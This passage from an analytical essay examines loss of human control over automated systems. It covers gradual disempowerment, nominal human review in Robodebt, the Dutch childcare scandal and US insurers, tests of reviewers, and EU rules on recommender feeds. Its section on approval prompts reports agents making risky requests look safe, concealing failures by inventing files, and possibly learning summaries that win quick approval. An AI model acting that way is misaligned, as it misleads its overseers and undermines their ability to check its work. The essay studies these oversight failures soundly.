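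On this account, a person or organisation needs four things to be in control:

- the ability to keep setting goals and to change them;
- a working control loop, which means sensing the surroundings, deciding what to do and acting;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety;
- sufficient agreement between goals, so that a department's targets, for example, serve the company's aims.

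AI can interfere with each of these. A feed that selects what people see affects their sensing, because they form their view of the world partly from it. AI-generated fake evidence can exceed a court's capacity to check it, even though no AI system has gained any power over the court. Chin and colleagues conclude that systems far below superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) can cause people to lose control, and that this potential has long existed.

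They also insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Suppose a viewer regularly opens a video app to watch for ten minutes and stays for an hour. She is failing to achieve her goal, so she has lost some control over her evenings, though probably not over her life. The operator, who wanted longer sessions and reliably gets them, is in control. Steering concerns the viewer's control, while oversight concerns the operator's, so the claim that "we have lost control" of such a feed is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies who "we" are.

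The definition is broad. Chin and colleagues include the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which issued discounts against company policy, and at the level of discount policy the airline had lost some control. By the same definition, a farmer whose crops regularly fail for lack of rain has lost control of his harvest, with no AI involved. Neither classification is wrong, but policymakers can learn very little about how worried to be from a term that applies to both a mistaken discount and the end of humanity. Specifying who lost control and at what level helps a lot. Stating how hard the loss would be to reverse, which Bengio and colleagues include in their definition, would help further. Chin and colleagues cite a proposal by Stix and co-authors to grade loss of control by its severity and persistence, which would do much the same.

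Changed goals are a bigger problem for this definition than trivial cases. Suppose a feed gradually makes the viewer want an hour of videos every evening. She sets that goal and reliably achieves it, so she seems to be back in control. Chin and colleagues try to exclude such cases by counting it as a loss when AI leads people to replace productive goals with unproductive ones, citing radicalisation by recommender systems as an example. But their definition includes no test of which goals are productive. It therefore needs a standard for acceptable changes in preferences, and none of the available standards settles the hard cases.

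One clear advantage of the broad definition is that it directs attention to what people want to keep, such as a reliable food supply. They could in principle keep it without directly controlling every AI system, and they could also have a stop button for every system and still not get what they want.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose oversight of economies, cultures and states. They argue that these institutions serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions depend on human work and thought. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that needs productive taxpayers has a reason to educate them,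 and an army of human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

If AI did most of this work more cheaply, institutions would need people less and so have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely mainly on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Institutions as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions and deceived no one.

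We can't detect this drift by asking the oversight question about one system at a time. For example, 1,000 haulage firms might let software choose their routes, suppliers and new staff, each with a competent manager who monitors the software and could switch it off. A firm that switched it off would have higher costs than its rivals, so none would. Every system would pass the oversight test, although no manager could change the direction of the industry.

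A government could still regulate all 1,000 firms, so the argument also depends on the claim that the decline of one institution weakens the others. Companies that profit from automation can lobby against limits on it. If the state instead taxes them and supports the people they no longer employ, those people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it solves the economic problem by relying more on politics.

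Disempowerment can be absolute, where people struggle to meet even their basic needs, or relative, where people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people who are comfortable but relatively disempowered would not be in control, because they would have a good life whatever they did.

Recommender systems play a fairly small part in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They note that creators already adapt their work to the "tastes" of recommendation algorithms, and they expect AI to become better at finding and exploiting psychological weaknesses. But most of the disempowerment they describe comes from AI replacing people rather than persuading them, so the small shifts in attitude found in experiments on feeds are weak evidence for or against their argument.

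The central premise is open to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, apparently because they vote. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need other people's labour, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that strong institutions can survive long after part of their economic basis has changed.

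*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did most of the work, the process might stop there. So far, the evidence that AI is replacing workers is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment, and others that found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

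Researchers also disagree about how such a process would end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that requires no such event, which makes it harder to recognise while it is happening. They propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular content that humans create. If these measures stayed flat as AI improved, that would be good evidence against their theory. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process if the theory is right.

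### How experts rated loss of human agency

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks, including loss of human agency and autonomy. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity within five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

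Experts did not rate loss of human agency among the five most severe risks, which averaged 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5 if governments and companies carried on as before. It was also not among the five they most often named as a top concern. But they gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Only five other risks stayed above 10%, so the estimate for loss of human agency was between 5% and 10%.

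That figure is high for a five-year period, and there are reasons to think it is too high. The experts specialised in AI risk, and each rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

The study's design may also have understated the danger compared with other risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture catastrophic harm from a cyberattack than from a gradual social change. Over-reliance on AI, a closely related risk, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth for severity, perhaps because they worried about harms that the scale didn't measure well. The five-year limit matters even more for gradual disempowerment, because a process that takes decades could be well under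 way by 2030 without having caused a catastrophe.

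## Cases where human review existed only on paper

Gradual disempowerment is a forecast, but governments and companies have already used software much simpler than today's AI to make large numbers of decisions that no person judged. Some of these decisions had no human review, and others had only nominal review, in which a person formally approved each decision without judging it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. Such claims make a system sound safe without any evidence that the human affects the outcome.

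### Robodebt

Suppose an Australian woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. Robodebt's software would divide that total by 26 and record A$1,000 of income for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed. The yearly total is right, but the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight.

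Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's overview of how the Robodebt scheme worked. The Department of Human Services first asked recipients to go online and explain the difference in their income figures. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the yearly total, the software averaged their income and raised a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

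Meers, Durvasula and colleagues describe in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* how compliance officers handled such mismatches before Robodebt. The officers asked for payslips and, if those didn't settle the matter, usually wrote to the employer. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only after officers had tried every possible means of finding the actual fortnightly income. The online system shifted this work to the recipients, and each week it sent about as many letters as the number of cases officers had investigated in a year.

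Many recipients couldn't check the figures themselves. The department demanded details going back about five years, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. It left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people online. Its 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so it had good reason to expect that most debts would rest on averages nobody had checked. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

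In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases but still raised a debt from the tax data if the recipient didn't respond. A clerk who applied the averaging rule carefully would have produced the same unlawful debt as the software. So a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* was only partly right to take the inquiry's key message to be that there should have been a human in the loop.

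Several other people questioned the rule itself. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the department's officers while they were preparing the proposal.

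In December 2016, newspapers ran many stories about wrong debts, and the next month the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. An official intentionally misled that inquiry, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited the report in response to critics. That July, Meers and colleagues, who worked in the Ombudsman's office, still described the debts as accurate given the information the department held. The department held only yearly totals, so "accurate" meant only that the software had divided those totals correctly.

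People could also appeal to a tribunal, but they first had to work out what had happened from notices that didn't explain the calculation. Some tribunal members ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department then corrected that person's debt but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level rulings, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. In August 2018 a law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that this use of averaging was not permissible, but that department never had the advice finalised.

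Two court cases in 2019 led the government to back down. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averages alone could not establish a debt. In November the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averages. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion.

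A court approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021. Evidence from the Royal Commission then led to a further claim, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The first payments were due from October 2026, and those needing individual assessment from mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

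The Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four. It referred neither for prosecution, because the admissions people made to it can't be used in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak.

No official judged the individual cases in Robodebt, so its failure had little to do with software influencing anyone's judgement. The organisation then disabled the checks on the scheme as a whole. Senior officials still had oversight, in the sense that they could notice, correct and stop the scheme, because they had received clear warnings and had the power to act. The Ombudsman was less able to intervene because officials misled him about the legal advice he needed.

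### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed childcare allowance files, but the system still ruined many families financially. The Dutch tax authority paid parents the allowance in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that these staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they didn't know whether the reason was a missing document or something irrelevant.

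The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations.

The model was only one source of the harm. In 2014 the tax authority suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the allowance of more than 200 families who used it, before checking whether each family had done anything wrong. Officials also read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's allowance if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might owe all €10,000. An official could see that this was disproportionate and still believe the law required it. The country's highest administrative court supported this strict reading until October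 2019.

In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in response to complaints from the families at the agency. Five months earlier, one of the authority's lawyers had advised that it had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. By then journalists, the families' lawyer and a few members of parliament had uncovered much of the affair.

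A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authority, the legislature and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered each wronged parent at least €30,000. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

The failure was therefore mostly in the organisation and the law it applied. The model may have contributed by sending officials files that already looked suspicious, but nobody has measured how much this changed their decisions. Replacing the model with a random draw would have removed the discrimination in choosing whom to check, but an honest family with incomplete receipts would still have faced the same demand.

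### Cigna and UnitedHealth

The American cases are harder to judge because much of the public information about them is allegations the companies dispute. Cigna, a large health insurer, used a program called PxDx that compared the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on Cigna's list of acceptable matches, the claim went to a company doctor for denial.

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that, according to former Cigna doctors, they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

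Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and sped up payment for common, low-cost tests. It also said the process denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment, though patients could still be left with the bill. Several patients sued in California in July 2023, arguing that Cigna's plans and state law entitled them to a doctor's judgement. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the patients' account was true.

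If the reported times are right, Cigna is the clearest example here of nominal review. The doctors had the training and formal authority to overrule the software but no time to use either, so the outcome hardly depended on whether its recommendations persuaded them.

In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over its use of a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares an elderly patient with earlier patients to estimate how long they will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The families allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care against the advice of patients' own doctors, and that it pressed employees to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. They also allege that nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed.

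UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care, and that medical directors, not the tool, make coverage decisions based on the official Medicare rules. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrode them. He allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of good faith, to proceed, but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

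A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed, since a company can also deny more care by tightening its criteria. If the families are right about the 1% target, the failure lay mostly in the organisation. An employee who believed a patient needed another week would have had to defend both that judgement and a missed target, whatever she thought of the prediction.

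### Why the override rate misleads

An insurer or agency accused of nominal review may reply that its staff do sometimes overrule the software. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 50 wrong. Four reviewers then check its work:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Tool errors corrected | New errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides 50 cases at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
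| Overrides 50 cases, 40 of them correctly | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Overrides 10 cases, all correctly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The random reviewer picks cases to override without looking at them. Since 5% of all cases contain an error, on average 2.5 of the 50 overrides correct an error, and the other 47.5 turn a right decision into a wrong one. This leaves 50 − 2.5 + 47.5 = 95 errors, nearly twice the 50 there would be without the reviewer.

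The second and third reviewers have the same override rate of 5%, but one leaves 95 errors and the other 20. The fourth overrides only a fifth as often as the random reviewer and leaves fewer than half as many errors. In yes-or-no cases, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. (If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, a reviewer may do good with a lower share.)

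Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 1% over a year, the tool may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped reading the cases. Rewarding a high rate could make matters worse, because the easiest way to raise it is by overriding more of the tool's recommendations without reading the cases.

### Better tests of a reviewer

The time a reviewer spends on each case is easy to measure, and very short times are strong evidence that the case wasn't properly reviewed, since nobody can judge a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Long times prove much less, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that don't grow when cases become more complex. They also propose recording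 whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

A manager can test a reviewer's attention directly by planting cases with known errors in the ordinary workload, counting how many the reviewer catches, and removing the rest before they affect anyone. A small sample can be enough to expose rubber-stamping. If a reviewer misses all of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably below 14%, because someone who caught 14% of errors would miss 20 in a row only about one time in 20. A more precise estimate requires more cases, since catching 14 of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

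The planted errors must resemble the tool's real ones, or the reviewer can pass by catching only obvious mistakes. The manager should also count how many correct cases the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The test also doesn't check whether the organisation's rules are sound. Officers in the manual version of Robodebt might have passed by catching every arithmetic error, because nobody would have planted the averaging rule itself as an error.

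An organisation can measure how far the tool sways reviewers by having them judge a random sample of cases without seeing its output. If reviewers agree with the tool in 80% of these blind cases and in 98% of similar cases where they see its answer first, its answer probably changes about 18 decisions in every 100. The randomised bail trial in Dane County made the same comparison and found a gap of less than six percentage points. A reviewer can also record an answer before seeing the tool's, as the two reliance measures for professionals require. A large gap could mean that the tool is better than the reviewers, so finding out whether they are following bad advice takes an independent check of which answers were correct.

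Appeals provide such a check, but only for the people who appeal. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate because patients won about nine in ten appeals, but it also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. On these figures alone, the number of wrong denials could be just 180, if only patients with strong cases appealed, or many tens of thousands, if most patients were too ill or discouraged to try. An independent doctor would have to re-examine a random sample of the denials nobody appealed to determine which is closer to the truth.

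A low appeal rate does not show that decisions are good. Successful appeals also do not help other people if the organisation treats each one as an isolated mistake, as Australia's Department of Human Services did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal rulings that raise wider legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and that the new tribunal publish its important first-level decisions.

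Mitchell and colleagues warn that timing reviewers and testing them with planted errors is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. Reviewers who know they are being timed will also spend longer on each case without necessarily checking it more carefully. Planted errors are probably harder to game than timing, as long as reviewers can't recognise them.

### Approval prompts for software agents

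Many software agents ask their user's permission before some steps of a task, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. The person who approves these steps is usually the one who wanted the task done, so she has a reason to let the agent continue. As the requests pile up, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Their position paper draws on earlier research and users' reports, and includes no new measurement of how common the problem is.

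Even a conscientious user has little time to check each request. If an agent makes 200 requests in a working day and she can spend an hour reviewing them, each gets 18 seconds. In that time she would have to understand the command, remember the overall plan and foresee what might go wrong. The agent can also make a request look safer than it is. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and another study in which agents concealed failures by, for example, inventing files.

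Approvals from tired reviewers could also affect how later agents behave. If a developer trains an agent on clicks of "approve", treating each one as a sign that the agent did well, the agent may learn to produce smooth, confident summaries that people approve quickly. This is close to what happened when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up ratings. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop in agents as a possibility and don't document a case.

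An obvious remedy is for the agent to ask less often. A developer can define in advance what the agent may do alone, have software check properties that need no judgement, and group related actions so that the user reviews one finished piece of work. If this reduces the 200 requests to 20, the same hour allows three minutes for each. But someone has to decide which 180 the user never sees. If one of those is dangerous, reading the other 20 carefully won't help her, just as a careful compliance officer couldn't have fixed a rule that the department had already adopted.

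Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and giving the approval role to someone who doesn't benefit from approving quickly. They answer the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. That seems right for actions nobody can undo, such as sending an email, but less convincing for file edits that the user can quickly reverse.

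Reviewers may soon lose interest even if they get fewer and better prompts. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, which is a light load, but they found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the task more stimulating, and they valued being able to share examples with one another.

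The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, and they were largely right. The team used the comments to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality before students saw any changes based on them. Eight tutors on one course can't show how reviewers behave in general, but people whose corrections seem to disappear have little reason to keep making them carefully.

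## Rules for recommender feeds

Nobody approves each video in a feed, so a law meant to change the feed has to work through the company that ranks the videos or through the choices the company gives users. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, does both. Some American states have tried to keep personalised feeds away from children, and China regulates algorithms and content together.

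### How the Digital Services Act applies to a ranking algorithm

The Act doesn't prescribe a ranking. It imposes several duties that affect one:

| Article | What the company must do | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Avoid interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free and informed choices | Online platforms, except small companies |
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of the ranking in its terms and conditions, and make it easy to switch if it offers several rankings | Online platforms, except small companies |
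| 34 and 35 | Assess the systemic risks of the service at least once a year, including those from its recommender system, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them | Very large platforms |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling | Very large platforms |
| 40 | Give researchers access to data for studying systemic risks | Very large platforms |

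*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the Act's effect on advertising, points out that advertisements are recommendations too, so users of very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) should also be able to turn off advertising based on profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests, from their personal data.

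Articles 34 and 35 matter most for the ranking. They require the company to assess the risks of its own service, including harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, and to choose its own remedies. An independent auditor checks its compliance every year. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, thinks the company has underestimated a risk or chosen a weak remedy, it can open proceedings and eventually fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act does not ban engagement signals, so the Commission has to show that the way a platform uses them creates a risk that the company failed to assess or reduce.

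A companion law, the Digital Markets Act, restricts ranking more directly by forbidding the largest platforms from favouring their own products. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2021 audit in which Amazon's recommenders favoured the company's private-label products over comparable ones from other sellers.

### Disclosure and data access

Article 27 requires a platform to name its most important ranking criteria and explain their relative importance. It doesn't require the platform to publish the weights, though X chose to. So a user who reads that viewing time is important can't tell whether they were shown an hour of unwanted videos because viewing time has a large weight or because "not interested" has a small one.

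Some companies have been slow to provide even the basic explanation. Facebook's page on how it recommends notifications left the main parameters blank until 24 March 2025 (Fabbri, 2026, *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*). The yearly audits may not catch subtler failures, such as a control that exists but has no noticeable effect. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined audit reports and found that auditors differed in how they verified users' controls over recommendations. The audits also overlooked how people experience those controls, although earlier research suggests that a control has little effect unless users understand it and can see their recommendations change.

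There seems to be no direct evidence that these explanations change what people see or do. This is unsurprising, because reading about a ranking doesn't change it. Disclosure could work indirectly, by giving researchers and regulators something to check.

Those researchers also need data. TikTok reported on disinfocode.eu that it received 207 applications from EU researchers for its research tools in the second half of 2025, accepted 130 and rejected 57. Acceptance varied between countries, from 10 of 11 applications in the Netherlands to 14 of 35 in Spain, though small numbers and differences between applicants could explain much of that. The tools cover public information such as captions, comments, likes and lists of followers. Researchers can use this to see which videos became popular, but not which ones the feed showed to a particular 15-year-old.

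Article 40 also gives researchers access to non-public data through a vetting procedure, which began only at the end of October 2025. This could eventually let outsiders do studies they have struggled to do, using exact records of what people saw. The Commission has also acted on researchers' access to public data, issuing preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 and fining X €120 million two months later, partly for obstructing such access. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and its poor archive of advertisements, but not its ranking.

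### The feed without profiling

Article 38 lets users opt out of personalised ranking but doesn't specify what should replace it. When TikTok introduced its alternative in 2023, an executive said in iDNES.cz's *Nikde neexistuje žádný důkaz, že TikTok může být hrozbou, říká jeho šéf* that it would draw on videos popular in the user's region. The company didn't expect the change to affect users or the platform much.

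That prediction seems to have been right. An unnamed Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). The figure is decent evidence that very few people use the option, but it isn't precise. It seems to have no published official source, and it isn't clear whether it counts everyone who has ever tried the feed or only current users.

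If 0.2% of users on a platform of 100 million switched to the feed without profiling, that would be 200,000 people. Suppose they would otherwise have seen the average number of harmful videos, and that switching halved it. Views of such videos across the platform would fall by 0.1%. To reduce them by 10%, one user in five would have to switch.

Low take-up doesn't prove that the other 99.8% are content with profiling. Some won't know the option exists. Others may dislike the profiled feed but like the alternative even less, since someone who wants fewer diet videos and more chess won't get that from a list of locally popular videos. On X, by contrast, about a quarter of Gauthier and colleagues' participants already used the chronological feed. That share is more than a hundred times as large, though the comparison is rough because these users had agreed to take part in a study. Part of the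 difference is probably due to X's design, which puts the chronological feed next to the ranked one and fills it with posts from accounts the user has chosen.

People will also restrict their own use if the tool suits them, as most participants did in the screen-time experiment that Brown cites. If few people use an opt-out, the reason may therefore be its design more than what users want. A regulator could check this by having platforms test different alternatives and positions on the screen.

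A Dutch case shows how much the design can matter. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling. As Fabbri recounts, it argued that the option was hard to find and that the apps returned to the profiled feed when a user reopened them or moved between the home page, the comments and the short videos. Users couldn't make their choice last. In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to respect the user's choice. Fabbri describes this as the first court ruling to apply the Act's provisions on the transparency and control of recommender systems.

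Even a prominent and lasting opt-out may not undo some of a feed algorithm's effects. This was apparently the case for X users who kept following accounts they had found through its algorithm. TikTok's alternative feed may avoid this problem because it depends on regional popularity instead of followed accounts.

### The cases on addictive design

The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024. Almost two years later, it announced its preliminary view that the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations together broke the Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

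According to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026), the Commission thinks that a constant supply of new videos rewards users for scrolling and puts them on "autopilot", which can lead to compulsive use. It says that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded obvious warning signs, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which users have an impulsive self, supports part of this argument, but heavy use at night doesn't prove compulsion, since a teenager may stay up because the videos are good.

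The Commission also found TikTok's existing remedies too weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parental controls work only if parents have the time and skill to set them up. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. It based these views on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to the Commission's questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

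TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers now want to test whether "addictive" is the correct term. The case doesn't depend entirely on the answer, because Articles 34 and 35 concern risks to well-being, and a feed can make people lose sleep without causing an addiction in the medical sense.

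On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Meta. According to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026), the Commission objected to infinite scroll and autoplay on Instagram and Facebook and said Meta had not done enough about the risks to users' mental health, including children's. Meta disputes the findings.

In the same month, the European Commission also took the preliminary view that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other people through the "For You" feed. A TikTok setting allowed the feed to recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user. This change would be easy to verify by checking whether minors' videos still appear in strangers' feeds. It is much harder to check whether a feed has become less compulsive.

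### The case against the "For You" feed

The findings of 6 November 2026 concern the ranking itself. Infobae, citing Politico, reports that this was the first time the Commission had treated recommendations based on users' engagement as an infringement.

The European Commission's main complaint in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* is a "rabbit hole effect". The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains the reasoning most fully. If someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the algorithm takes this as interest and recommends more. Repeated exposure may increase anxiety, lower self-esteem or worsen an existing eating disorder. The Commission thinks TikTok did not adequately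 assess this risk or effectively reduce it.

This use of "rabbit hole" is broader than the one researchers tested on YouTube, because it requires only repetition. A hundred mild videos about dieting could be a problem for someone with an eating disorder, even if the videos never become more extreme.

TikTok already mixes in other kinds of videos, but in the Commission's view this doesn't make similar videos appear much less often. It also says that the "Not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices. An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. A user who often presses "Not interested" on diet videos still tends to watch them to the end. The platform ranks a diet video against a cooking video, giving a finished video and a like a weight of 1 each:

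| | P(finish) | P(like) | P("not interested") | "Not interested" at −5 | "Not interested" at −10 | At −5, without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet video | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| Cooking video | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

With the original weights, the diet video comes first, even though the user is five times as likely to reject it. Either doubling the weight on rejections or ignoring viewing time puts the cooking video first.

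The Commission has proposed both of these changes. It wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, to make the controls easier to find and use, and to test the algorithm regularly.

Without viewing time, a platform would have less information about each user, because every video a person watches produces a viewing time, while many people rarely press a button. The platform would then measure tastes less accurately, which in Haupt's model can push a feed towards whatever the majority likes. A boy with an unusual hobby might lose the videos he enjoys, while popular diet videos stayed in everyone's feed. Ranking by explicit preferences has drawbacks too. It made the feed more one-sided when Milli and colleagues tried it on tweets, and someone with an eating disorder may ask for more videos about losing weight.

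Regular testing might therefore be the most useful of the proposed changes, as long as it measures harm as well as exposure. TikTok could randomly assign some users to a ranking that ignores viewing time, count how often they still received long runs of videos on the same sensitive subject, and ask them some weeks later how they felt. If the runs became shorter but people felt no better, the new ranking would have changed what they saw without reducing the harm.

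The Commission's claim about exposure is better supported than its claim about harm. TikTok ranks videos partly by how likely people are to finish them, so repetition is likely. Clubic's *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* reports that, for the effects on mental health, investigators relied on risk assessments, internal documents and interviews with specialists, including psychologists and psychiatrists. Expert opinion is reasonable evidence of a risk, which is what the Act covers. It doesn't show how many people the feed has made ill, and the field experiments on ranking studied adults and mostly measured political attitudes.

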